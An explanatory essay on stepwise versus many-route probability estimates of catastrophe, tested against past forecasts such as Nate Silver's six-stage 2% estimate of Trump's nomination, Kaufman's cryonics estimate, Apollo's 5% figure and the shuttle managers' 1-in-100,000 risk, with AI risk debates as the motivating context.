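# Past forecasts as tests of stepwise and many-route reasoning about catastrophe

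## How can a past forecast test a way of estimating risk?

A catastrophe that has never happened has no past frequency, so people have to estimate its probability from smaller judgements, usually in one of two ways. A *stepwise* (or conjunctive) estimate lists the things that must all happen before the disaster and multiplies their probabilities. A *many-route* (or disjunctive) estimate lists separate ways the disaster could happen, any one of which would be enough, and combines their probabilities. Stepwise estimates tend to be low and many-route estimates high. Both appear in the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and the choice between them can change the estimate a lot.

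The forecasts in that debate can't be checked against an outcome yet, but older ones can. Nate Silver, an American election forecaster, split Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages and multiplied their probabilities to get 2%. Trump won the nomination, which people who distrust multiplying can cite as evidence. During the Cold War, several prominent people forecast a nuclear war that has not happened, and people who distrust long lists of dangers can cite those forecasts. How strong this evidence is depends on what the two methods compute and on how much can be learned about a probability from a single outcome.

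### Multiplying steps

Suppose an online shop shows an advertisement to 1,000 people. If 5% click, 20% of those who click put something in the basket, and half of those who fill a basket pay, the shop makes five sales. Web businesses call this series of steps a conversion funnel. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a blog post defending stepwise estimates, Jeff Kaufman (2016) observes that funnel forecasts do pretty well, and much better than guessing the overall rate directly.

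Each percentage in the funnel is a share of the people who got through the stage before. That makes it a *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given that certain others have happened. The general rule, which mathematicians call the chain rule, is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The rule is exact even when the steps are not independent. A forecaster can replace P(B given A) with P(B) only if A and B are *independent*, meaning that the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other. In the shop, half of the people with full baskets pay, but only 0.5% of everyone who saw the advertisement does. Using 0.5% for the last step would make the estimate a hundred times too low.

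Small changes in the probabilities of the steps can greatly change their product. Six steps at 50% each give 1.6%, while six at 90% give 53%. Dependence between steps can matter just as much. If each of six steps has a 50% chance taken alone, but all six depend on the same underlying fact, the other five are certain once the first has happened, so the chance of all six is 50%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term *multiple-stage fallacy* for a group of mistakes that make stepwise estimates too low. As Kaufman quotes him, forecasters multiply absolute probabilities where they need conditional ones, and even those who know better don't revise their beliefs enough when they only imagine the early steps succeeding. They also overlook other ways of reaching a stage. And because people tend to give each stage a middling probability, a long enough list of stages will bring any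 estimate close to zero. In *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky adds that readers who have studied overconfidence are especially prone to the fallacy, because the high conditional probabilities that a chain may need seem overconfident to them.

The chain rule itself is still valid. Kaufman had used a list of steps to estimate whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work, and Yudkowsky cited the estimate as an egregious case. Kaufman replied that he had made every figure conditional on the earlier steps going right, and that he saw only one serious path to revival. He conceded that it is really hard to imagine surprising early steps as vividly as if one had watched them happen. Shortening the list is also risky. Carlsmith (2022) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that using very few premises, or guessing the conclusion directly, can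 hide how many conditions must all hold. Carlsmith treats his own stepwise figure as a lower bound, since the catastrophe could also happen without all of his premises being true.

### Combining routes

A car may fail to start because the battery is flat, because the tank is empty or because the starter motor has died. Any one of these will do. If there are *n* independent routes, each with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them leads to the failure is

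1 − (1 − p)^n.

Like the stepwise rule, the formula multiplies probabilities. Each route stays closed with probability 1 − p, the product is the chance that all of them stay closed, and 1 minus that product is the chance of trouble. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes an experiment with marbles. Drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, with the marble put back each time, has a probability of 0.48. Drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red has a probability of 0.52. When subjects could bet on either of these or on a draw with a 50% chance, most preferred the seven-in-a-row bet to the 50% draw, and the 50% draw to the at-least-once bet. Both times they chose the less likely event. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to anchoring, in which people start from the probability of a single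 draw and adjust too little.

Unaided intuition tends to overestimate the probability that every step in a chain will happen, and to underestimate the probability that at least one of many routes will lead to the outcome. Writing out the parts helps correct this, but it can also overcorrect. The essay *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the reverse of the error Yudkowsky criticized. A forecaster who slightly overestimates each of many routes will get a large total, even though no single estimate looks unreasonable. For example, ten independent routes at 5% each give a total probability of about 40%, while ten at 10% give about 65%.

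The 65% depends heavily on the routes being independent. If all ten routes need the same thing to be true (that a certain weapon works, say) and each is certain to succeed once it is, the answer is 10%, because either all ten succeed or none does. Such a shared fact is called a *common cause*. With the individual probabilities held fixed, a forecaster who ignores a common cause will overestimate the risk when combining many routes and underestimate it when multiplying steps.

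Reactors rely on backups, so engineers have had to estimate how often backups fail together. Suppose each of two pumps fails once in a thousand demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million demands. But if one failure in a hundred takes out both pumps, through a shared design fault or the same botched maintenance, they fail together about 20 times in a million. In *Issue 145*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission removed such common-cause failures from the risk calculations for five American plants. The calculated frequency of core damage fell by about a third on average, with reductions ranging from 12% to 59% across the plants. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, report that reactor models still treat common-cause failures as important contributors to risk.

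Most serious risk calculations combine stepwise and many-route reasoning. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of an accident from the chances of smaller failures. They treat each route to the accident as a chain of steps, then combine the chains. Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, illustrates the method with the Concorde that crashed in July 2000. The crash followed a chain of four steps, in which a tyre burst on debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. Cracked wings and engine defects would have started other chains. More than 10% of the fleet's earlier tyre failures had punctured a fuel tank, so Concordes had already gone partway down this chain before the crash.

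Years of exposure combine in the same way as routes, since a disaster in any one year is enough. In *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (2012), Hellman calculates that a risk of 1% a year comes to about 63% over a century, whereas simple addition would give 100%. A risk of 1 in 500 a year accumulates to roughly 15% over an 80-year life, which Hellman rounds in *Rethinking National Security* to close to the one in six risk of Russian roulette. Because risk accumulates over time, Hellman refuses to speak of "the probability of a nuclear war" without naming a period.

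The risks in different years can also share a common cause. If a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 2% a year or zero, the average is 1% a year, but the total risk over a century is 43%, not the 63% that a known risk of 1% a year would give. A constant rate is also a simplification. Hellman estimates that the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk in 66 years of nuclear deterrence. He uses a constant rate for the future because nobody can predict when the next such month will come.

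### What one outcome can show

A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was exactly 0% or 100%. If an event given a 2% chance happens, the forecaster may have been wrong or just unlucky, since events with a 2% probability happen one time in fifty.

An outcome can still favour one forecast over another. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly it does so. It is the probability one forecast gave to the observed outcome, divided by the probability the other gave it. If one forecaster gave an event a 2% chance, another gave it 20%, and the event happens, the evidence favours the second by 10 to 1. A reader who had trusted the first forecaster over the second by 4 to 1 should now favour the second by 10 to 4.

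If the event does not happen, the evidence favours the first forecaster by only about 1.2 to 1, because the first gave that outcome a 98% chance and the second gave it 80%. It would take about eleven separate non-events of this kind to offset the evidence from one event. Non-events are therefore weak evidence against moderate warnings, though they count heavily against someone who gave the event a 95% chance.

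A likelihood ratio compares numbers, and a bad number can come out of a sound method. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a useful way of separating the possibilities. A calculated probability, they point out, is only the probability of the disaster if the argument behind the calculation holds. They write the full probability as

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A),

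where X is the disaster and A is the soundness of the argument. Take a report that puts a disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report is flawed, and one in a thousand that the disaster happens if it is, the real figure is just over one in a million, a thousand times higher. The correction hardly matters for a moderate estimate such as 10%. For a tiny one it can swamp everything else, and the same reasoning pulls down estimates very close to 100%. Ord and colleagues then divide the ways an argument can fail into an inadequate background theory, an inadequate model and a plain mistake in the calculation. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through the last of these, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

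Many forecasts from the same source can also be tested for *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. Of the events a forecaster puts at 10%, about one in ten should occur. A single forecast is not enough to measure this. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people set limits on 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. Events to which the subjects' limits assigned a probability of 10% occurred 24% of the time.

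Someone who knows nothing about tomorrow's weather can still be perfectly calibrated by quoting the long-run frequency of rain every day. Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, notes that many known tests cannot distinguish a competent forecaster from an ignorant one who answers strategically, and shows that where a test can do so, the best tests take the form of likelihood ratios. A more basic problem for catastrophes is that few people have published long runs of forecasts about them. The forecasts that survive are mostly famous cases, which are a biased sample. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 2% to each of fifty unrelated events has a 64% chance of seeing at least one happen, and people will remember that one. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that most of the argument about long-range forecasts is anecdotal in this way, with optimists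 listing hits and pessimists listing misses.

### Four questions for each case

The famous cases can still teach something if each one first has to pass through the same four questions.

1. Did the forecaster really build the estimate from steps or routes? A flat judgement that war is coming does not become a many-route estimate because wars can start in several ways. If the reasons came after the number, its failure is no test of the method.

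2. Did the estimate carry a number and a deadline? Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which nobody can score without knowing what counts as reliable. Some careful work gives no number at all. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out several pathways to disaster, trace one as a chain of six transitions, and warn that alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities need checking before anyone makes claims about overall risk. They decline to estimate a probability of extinction, so no outcome could score their analysis for calibration.

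3. Has the deadline passed? Carlsmith's figure, more than 10% by 2070, could come true early but cannot fail early. A forecast of 1% a year has no final date, and each quiet year counts against it only slightly.

4. Does the error come from the structure, or only from the inputs or from luck? One way to find out is to keep the structure and correct the inputs. If six steps at 50% should have been six at 90%, the same multiplication gives 53%, and there was nothing wrong with multiplying. The structure is at fault when the list contained a step that the event did not need, left out a route, or treated things with a common cause as separate. If neither kind of mistake turns up, the forecaster may simply have been on the wrong end of a fair 2%.

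## Why did the six-stage estimate give Trump a 2 percent chance?

Nate Silver published "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom" on 6 August 2015, the day of the first Republican debate. Trump had been in the race for less than two months and already led the polls. The case matters here only for its method, since a nomination isn't a catastrophe.

American parties choose their presidential candidates through state contests that begin in Iowa and New Hampshire and run from February to June. The contests award delegates, and a candidate who collects a majority of them wins the nomination at the summer convention. Silver divided the campaign into six stages, which *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a later reference entry on Yudkowsky's argument, lists by name:

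1. Free-for-all, the early months with a crowded field
2. Heightened scrutiny, as the voting approaches
3. Iowa and New Hampshire
4. Winnowing, when weaker candidates drop out
5. Delegate accumulation
6. Endgame, including any fight at the convention

Nate Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of the six stages. Multiplying those chances gives about 1.6%, which he rounded to 2%. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* quotes his conclusion that Trump was "almost certainly doomed, sooner or later."

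Silver raised his estimate slowly, and mostly for reasons unrelated to the stages. In September he told CNN that Trump had about a 5% chance. He argues in the transcript in Grabien's *Nate Silver* that no candidate like Trump had ever won a nomination, and that September poll leaders often did not come close to winning. By November he said "considerably less than 20 percent". WHYY's *Fear not, Trump will still crash and burn in the '16 primaries* reports his reasoning that Trump had 25 to 30% of the quarter of Americans who call themselves Republicans, which is only 6 to 8% of the electorate, and that most primary voters decide in the last month. His estimate was 12 or 13% in early January 2016, according to Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*.

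Ted Cruz, Trump's main remaining rival, left the race in early May. Political Wire's *Wrong on Trump* (2016) quotes Silver admitting the next day that "we basically got the Republican race wrong." The convention nominated Trump in July.

### The test in March

Yudkowsky wrote about the forecast in March 2016, when Trump had passed the first four stages. He conceded that it was too late to register a disagreement in advance, and that a low estimate in August might not have been crazy. He objected to the 50% estimates for each of the two remaining stages, which together implied that Trump now had a 25% chance of the nomination. Bettors on prediction markets put it at 74%.

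This is a better test of the method than the final result. A forecaster who gives 2% to something that happens can always blame bad luck, but the 25% depends only on what Silver thought would happen if Trump got as far as March, not on how likely Trump was to get there.

This still isn't a decisive test. The 74% was itself a forecast, and Trump's eventual win favours it over 25% by only about 3 to 1. Besides knowing that Trump had passed four stages, the bettors knew how large his victories were and which rivals were left. Silver set his figures in August and had to allow for Trump barely surviving those stages as well as winning them easily, so part of the gap comes from seven months of news.

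### Yudkowsky's diagnosis

The mistakes that Yudkowsky groups under the multiple-stage fallacy fit Silver's forecast unevenly.

His main explanation is that the estimate used unconditional probabilities. He thinks Silver was probably picturing the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates in the spring, instead of a Trump who had already beaten the field for months. That is a guess about Silver's thinking, and one passage of the article counts against it. Silver wrote that if Trump "made it this far", the Republican Party would go to extraordinary lengths to stop him, which is a conditional judgement. It came from *The Party Decides*, an influential political science book which holds that party insiders steer nominations towards reliable, electable candidates. If the book was right, each success would make the party fight harder, and 50% could have been a genuine conditional probability.

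Yudkowsky's point about surprises that are only imagined is consistent with this. Someone who thinks Trump is a joke can write "suppose he wins the early states" without changing their mind, but might change it after watching him win them. This is probably the most plausible of Yudkowsky's points about Silver, though nothing Silver wrote in August could confirm it.

Another possible cause of the low estimate is that it neglected alternative routes to the nomination. In March, Yudkowsky didn't think these had played a critical role, but the later entry points out that Trump won enough delegates in stage five to make a convention fight in stage six unnecessary. Five stages at 50% each give about 3%, so adding the sixth halved the estimate. Silver could not have known in August that Trump would win outright, but he could have noticed that a candidate who finishes stage five with a majority of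 delegates faces almost no further obstacles, so his figure for stage six should have been well above 50%.

The estimate also reflects a pull towards middling probabilities. Silver seems to have used 50% for all six stages more as a default than as a measurement, since six such different hurdles are unlikely to have been equally hard. To reach the market's 74%, the last two stages needed probabilities of something like 90% and 80%, and Yudkowsky asks how overconfident those would have sounded without a market to support them. A forecaster who is too timid about every stage can therefore end up too confident that the whole sequence will fail, which readers argued about under Yudkowsky's post.

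Finally, a forecaster can choose how many stages to list, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more. Silver's list sensibly follows the primary calendar, and there is no sign that he padded it. But if he had merged the two stages before the voting and the two at the end, four stages at 50% each would have given 6%. Eight stages would have given 0.4%. If the answer halves whenever somebody splits a stage, the 50% can't be based on anything real about the stages.

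### What passing a stage reveals

A burglar faces a safe with ten locks and has a 90% chance of picking each. The chance of opening all ten is about 35%, and people tend to guess much higher. van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, suggests that they may have a good reason. Anyone who watched a real burglar open nine locks would conclude that this was a very good burglar, and would expect the tenth to open too. In real life the early locks are evidence about the later ones. (Tversky and Kahneman's marbles are different, because a red marble reveals nothing about the next draw from a bag whose contents are known.)

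The same reasoning works for a candidate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Trump is a strong candidate, who passes each stage with probability 90%, and a 90% chance that he is a weak one, who passes each with probability 45%. The chance of passing the first stage is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.495,

or about 50%, just as Silver had it. If the stages were independent, all six would come to less than 2%. But they share a common cause, the strength of the candidate, so the correct sum is

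0.1 × 0.9⁶ + 0.9 × 0.45⁶ ≈ 0.053 + 0.007 ≈ 0.06.

The 6% comes almost entirely from the possibility that Trump is strong. A weak candidate has less than a 1% chance of getting through six stages, so anyone who gets through is probably not weak.

| Stages passed | Chance he is strong | Chance of passing the next stage | Chance of the nomination | Chance of the nomination at 50% per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
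| 0 | 10% | 50% | 6% | 2% |
| 1 | 18% | 53% | 12% | 3% |
| 2 | 31% | 59% | 23% | 6% |
| 3 | 47% | 66% | 39% | 13% |
| 4 | 64% | 74% | 59% | 25% |
| 5 | 78% | 80% | 80% | 50% |

After four stages the chance of the nomination is 59%, much closer to the market's 74% than to 25%. The whole rise follows from beliefs the forecaster already held at the start, which were not very optimistic about Trump's chances.

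The table multiplies the probabilities using the ordinary chain rule, and the six figures in the third column multiply to 6%. The mistake in the last column is keeping the probability at 50% no matter how many stages the candidate has survived.

Besides Trump's strength, the real stages shared an unusually divided Republican field and party rules that rewarded whoever came first in it. In January 2016, Sam Wang, a Princeton neuroscientist who analyses election polls, pointed out in *Does Trump's ceiling matter?* (Wang, 2016) that in most of the early states, candidates below a threshold would get no delegates. The threshold was 20% in Texas, Georgia and three other states. Wang concluded that Trump could win even if his support never rose above 30%. A forecaster who lowered Trump's odds at every stage because of that supposed ceiling would have been counting one doubtful belief several times.

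### The argument over cryonics

Yudkowsky added that Silver had done nothing on the scale of Jeff Kaufman's cryonics estimate. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, Kaufman (2011) was deciding whether to spend about $300 a year on cryonics, and reckoned that he would sign up if the odds were better than 1 in 33. He listed about thirty things that could go wrong, including bad paperwork, a nuclear war and a future in which nobody wants to revive him. He told Yudkowsky that his figures were conditional. For instance, he estimated the chance of his cryonics company going out of business assuming that society had not already collapsed.

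It is harder to say whether Kaufman had imagined the early successes vividly enough. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post gave an example. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and the storage would both go well. If they did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, and in that future somebody would be much more likely to develop the technology for revival. To account for this, Kaufman would have had to reconsider each of some thirty probabilities in light of all the earlier ones, which would be very difficult.

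There was also a dispute about the list itself. Kaufman had listed ways to fail, so his stepwise estimate of success was also a many-route estimate of failure. *Unpacking* an event, or describing it as a list of specific ways it could happen, tends to raise the probability people give it, so a long list of failures could make failure look too likely. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* Kaufman admits that this had affected his first version, where the entries marked "other" added up to a 75% chance of failure. He says he had fixed the problem by his second version, though Yudkowsky still regarded that one as an unpacking trick.

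The second version, *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012), provides some evidence on this point. Kaufman took six people, including himself, through the same two dozen questions. One of them, Kelly, estimated a 65% chance of success, while Kaufman estimated 1 in 1,500. They disagreed most about whether current freezing methods preserve everything that matters. Kelly put the chance that they don't at zero, and Kaufman put it at 95% after reading a neuroscientist's account of the damage to synapses. This disagreement alone accounted for a twentyfold difference between their estimates.

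People can evidently work through a long list of questions without reaching a tiny number, by answering "almost certainly fine" to most of them, as Kelly must have done. The exercise can't settle who was right, because nobody has yet been revived or is known to be beyond revival. But it did trace the disagreement to a question that a neuroscientist could help to answer, which the two estimates alone, 1 in 2 and 1 in 1,500, would not have done.

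Yudkowsky advised never using this style of reasoning. Kaufman thought two examples were too few to support that advice and asked for more, including successes as well as failures. Another commenter recalled that the best forecasters in a large tournament had broken questions into steps all the time. Despite these objections, the term "multiple-stage fallacy" caught on, and people now use it to argue against low estimates of AI risk.

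### Silver's explanation and Wang's

In a post-mortem published on 18 May 2016, Silver wrote, "We didn't just get unlucky," and blamed the lack of a statistical model rather than the stages. Grindley reports in *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right* that almost every other forecast on Silver's site came from such a model, but the early Trump numbers were what Silver called "subjective odds", or educated guesses. *Nate Silver and predicting Trump* (2016) quotes him as saying that without a model, he "got anchored" on his first forecast and was slow to move from it.

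Silver had not built a model because he had so little data. The modern nomination process dates only from 1972, and the records are patchy. Morris concludes that a model built on so few races might not have done much better than Silver's estimate.

Silver also thought he had "over-learned" the lesson of an earlier mistake, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. In the 2012 race he had criticized experts for writing off Herman Cain, a businessman who briefly surged, and Cain dropped out a month later. Silver said he then became the overconfident expert himself. He warned against overcorrecting next time by overrating every candidate who resembles Trump.

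In a passage quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver says that 2% or 5% was too low, but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". He based this partly on six to eight earlier candidates who resembled Trump, all of whom had lost. Their raw success rate is zero, but a standard correction adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss. This correction assumes that every possible success rate was equally likely at the start. It gives Trump a 1 in 10 chance if there were eight earlier candidates, and 1 in 8 if there were six.

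The corrected estimate depends on its starting point. One of Wang's readers noted that with about sixteen candidates running, Silver could just as well have started from a chance of 1 in 16. If that starting point is given the weight of sixteen imaginary races, the estimate drops to between 4% and 5%. Another reader objected to the comparison group, asking why Jesse Jackson, Gary Hart and Newt Gingrich should count as comparable to Trump.

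Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, was also suspicious of the revised figure. He remarked that it was high enough to reduce the embarrassment but low enough to stay credible, and doubted that Silver would have revised anything if Trump had lost. In his view, the polls had correctly pointed to Trump for months, and Silver had overruled them. Wang (2016), in *Thoughts on Faulty Priors*, had already said in January that a commitment to *The Party Decides* made it hard to accept what the polls were showing. Wang (2016), in *Did data journalism lose*, also suspected motivated reasoning, since Silver's team plainly found Trump disagreeable.

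This criticism is strong for the winter, because by the end of 2015 the polls were a good reason to abandon the 2% estimate. It is weak for August, when the six stages appeared, because the polls then gave neither Wang nor Silver much reason to expect a Trump victory. Wang himself says the time when an observer could have recognised Trump as a serious contender came somewhere between July 2015 and January 2016. In a comment that August on his own site, the Princeton Election Consortium, he compared Trump's standing with that of Cain, Gingrich and others when they "crashed and burned".

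### How much of the error came from multiplying?

Betting odds give a rough idea of what a reasonable person could have forecast at the time. On the day of Silver's article, The Washington Times (2015) reported odds of 7 to 1 against Trump's nomination, which imply a 12.5% chance, or about 10% after allowing for the bookmaker's margin. *Here are the odds that Donald Trump will actually become president* (Addady, 2015) reported that William Hill was offering 14 to 1 on Trump winning the presidency, which implies nearly 7% before the margin. He could hardly become president without the nomination, so the implied chance of his being nominated was at least that high. Betting odds partly reflect what customers enjoy betting on, but these agree with Silver's later view that about 10% would have been fair.

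If so, his 1.6% was about six times too low. In the strong-or-weak example, letting the later probabilities rise explains most of that gap. It raises the answer from 1.6% to 6%, a factor of four, without changing the first stage. Raising the chance that Trump was strong from 10% to 18% explains the rest, and lifts the first stage only to 53%. On these numbers, leaving the later stages at 50% was a larger error than underrating Trump at the outset.

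The correction for dependence grows with the difference between strong and weak candidates. If they were identical, no correction would be needed. If a strong candidate passed every stage and a weak one failed at the first, a 50% chance of passing the first stage would mean a 50% chance of the nomination. The first number on Silver's list was therefore compatible with a chance of nomination anywhere from 2% to 50%, depending on the five numbers after it.

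Better figures in the same six-stage structure would have given a better answer, so none of this shows that multiplying the probabilities was the mistake. Only the endgame stage was arguably unnecessary. Jean-Pierre Beugoms, who had an outstanding record in a forecasting tournament run for the US intelligence agencies, also began with a list of obstacles. Penn Today's *Penn-trained 'Superforecasters' Outpredict Pundits in 2016 Elections* describes how he tested the pundits' reasons why Trump could not win one at a time and decided that none of them applied. IBTimes UK's *Just-world bias has twisted media coverage of the Donald Trump campaign* reports that he put Trump at 68% on 18 November 2015. Beugoms is easy to pick out with hindsight, and he had three more months of polls than Silver had in August, but his forecast shows that examining obstacles separately doesn't have to produce a low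 estimate.

It's also doubtful that Silver got his number from the stages. In June, before he had published any stages, he wrote that Trump "isn't a real candidate", according to Washington Examiner's *Nate Silver*. In September he reached 5% from historical comparisons alone. In December, according to Business Insider, he added a line to the August article saying that the most difficult hurdles were still to come, which suggests he believed the party would eventually step in. The six 50% figures look more like an expression of that belief than the basis for it.

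Silver's January forecast supports the same conclusion. With two of the six stages almost over, a 50% chance of getting through each of the remaining four implied about 6%. Silver by then gave Trump 12 or 13%, so he had already raised his estimate by more than his stages required. At about the same time, Betfair's customers gave Trump 34%, according to The Week's *Donald Trump is now the betting markets' favorite*. Silver's estimate was still far lower, even though he was no longer multiplying the probabilities of separate stages.

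## What went wrong with calculated risks at NASA and in mortgage securities?

NASA, the American space agency, calculated a risk for its Moon programme that looks far too pessimistic, and later one for the space shuttle that was far too optimistic. A risk calculated from the parts of a spacecraft ought to be more reliable than one calculated from the stages of a campaign, because engineers can test a valve repeatedly, whereas Silver could not rerun a stage of the primaries to see how often a candidate survives it. The agencies that rated mortgage securities before the financial crisis of 2008 had even more data, yet one of them underestimated the risk of the securities it rated safest by a factor of more than two hundred.

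### The 5% figure for Apollo

Rocket engineers had to think about long chains early because their rockets kept failing. Jones (2015), in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions*, credits Robert Lusser, who worked on the German V-1 during the Second World War, with the rule that a system's reliability is the product of the reliabilities of the parts that must all work. Under this rule, a complicated machine can be unreliable even when each part rarely fails. If a spacecraft has 1,000 such parts and each has a 0.3% chance of failing on a flight, the chance that they all work is 0.997^1000, or about 5%. If each part has a 0.03% chance of failing instead, the chance that they all work is 74%. Lusser later joined Wernher von Braun's rocket team in the United States, calculated that its plans for reaching the Moon would fail, and returned to Germany.

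NASA's own early estimates were not much better. *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (Jones, 2019) describes a calculation by the team under Joseph Shea that drew up Apollo's initial architecture. Even if everything worked as well as it ever had, the team expected to lose 30 astronauts for every 3 who came back, a survival chance of about 9%. A separate NASA risk analysis put the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely at less than 5%. The head of the agency felt that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and ended the work.

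Six of the seven attempts to land then succeeded. Apollo 13 turned back after an oxygen tank exploded, and its crew survived. The Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in 1967, but no Apollo astronaut died in space. If each mission had had a 5% chance of success, the probability of six or more successes in seven would have been about 1 in 10 million, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

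It is less clear what event the 5% referred to. Jones gives neither a date nor a spacecraft design for it. Shea's figure dates from the planning stage, before the spacecraft that flew existed, and the 5% may too. President Kennedy also used the phrase "landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely" to describe the whole programme's goal. If the analysts meant the chance that Apollo would ever achieve that goal, the forecast can be scored on only one outcome, to which it gave a probability of slightly less than 1 in 20. That would still count against the forecast, but much less heavily.

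Other people multiplied component estimates and got quite different answers. A post in the forum thread *Apollo 11's chance of failure* cites a 1996 paper by the risk analyst J. R. Fragola for Apollo-era estimates of the chance of success, which were 88% for the launch vehicle, 90% for the command module and 95% for the lunar module. Their product is 75% per mission, which would give a 44% chance of a record at least as good as the actual one. The post is a second-hand source, but if its figures are right, the same method could produce either a hopeless forecast or a reasonable one.

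Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, attribute the problem to the inputs. Analysts who were unsure how often a subsystem would fail used a deliberately pessimistic value instead of an average. This caution is sensible when deciding how strong to make a bracket, but it compounds across a whole spacecraft. In the example with 1,000 parts, overstating each failure rate tenfold lowers the calculated chance of success from 74% to 5%. Because any one part could cause the failure, this is the same error as slightly overestimating the probability of each route in a long list of dangers.

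Jones argues instead that people who knew the risk was terrible worked obsessively to reduce it. If so, the estimate was a *self-defeating forecast*, a warning that fails to come true because people acted on it. After the fire, NASA did alter the cabin atmosphere, remove flammable materials and add ways to escape, and anyone could challenge a design at any time. NASA's *What Made Apollo A Success* names the depth and breadth of testing as the most important reason for the spacecraft's reliability. Rice, in *Apollo Experience Report Safety Activities*, gives much of the credit to NASA management's emphasis on safety. Both are NASA's accounts of its own success, though the extensive testing certainly took place.

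The flight record can't show which explanation is right, because making every part ten times more reliable changes the calculation exactly as much as finding that the analysts had underestimated every part's reliability tenfold. The order of events helps a little. Few engineers can have acted on the 5% figure, since the head of NASA suppressed it. Shea's team did know its own estimate, but the best documented changes came after the fire that killed a crew, and nobody had foreseen that fire, including people who expected to lose most of their crews. Frank Borman, an astronaut on the review board, said that "none of us gave any serious consideration to a fire in the spacecraft." Probably the inputs were too pessimistic and the spacecraft also got safer, and neither explanation implies that the mistake was multiplying.

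The head of reliability and safety for Apollo decided that "statistics don't count for anything", and NASA switched to listing possible failures without probabilities. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, calls this decision the fundamental cause of the shuttle disasters, because designers with no figure for the risk felt free to put the crew beside the rockets and leave out an escape system. This is probably too strong, since Jones also explains that NASA could get a shuttle only by promising that it would be cheap and pay for itself, and that the same design choices saved money and weight. Bell and Esch (1989), in *The Space Shuttle*, also point to politics and to NASA's engineering culture.

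### Where the shuttle's 1 in 100,000 came from

The shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Challenger broke up during launch in January 1986, on the program's 25th flight, and Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in 2003. Each accident killed seven astronauts.

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of Challenger. He found, as he wrote in *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

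The chance of two losses in 135 flights was about 24% if the engineers' risk estimate was right and less than one in a million if the managers' was, a likelihood ratio of about 260,000 to 1 in the engineers' favor. Few forecasts of a rare disaster have failed so clearly. If the managers had reached their number by multiplying the probabilities of a chain of component failures, this failure would be the best available argument against stepwise estimates.

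NASA did not calculate its low estimates of the risk of shuttle booster failure. It needed a risk study because the shuttle was due to launch Galileo, a space probe carrying plutonium. According to Jones, the study found that solid-fuel boosters had historically failed about once in 40 launches, but NASA "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. Air Force reviewers objected that these figures had no quantitative justification, and thought the rate was about 1 in 100, based on the record. An internal analysis at NASA's Johnson Space Center then put the probability of booster failure at 1 in 100,000. Paté-Cornell and Dillon confirm that this last figure was expert opinion, not the result of a formal analysis of the system.

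Feynman quotes a 1985 NASA document's justification that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." He asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. He based his own estimate on nearly 2,900 launches of solid-fuel rockets, 121 of which had failed. Allowing for the early failures of new designs, he thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature rocket. Special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle used two boosters, which doubles the risk.

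The calculations that NASA's contractors did carry out gave a higher risk of losing a shuttle than the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that early analyses, which used experts' opinions as inputs, put the risk at about one in several thousand flights. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, also plot an analysis by Weatherwax that gave 1 in 35. That was twice the rate at which NASA eventually lost shuttles, but a far better forecast than the managers' estimate.

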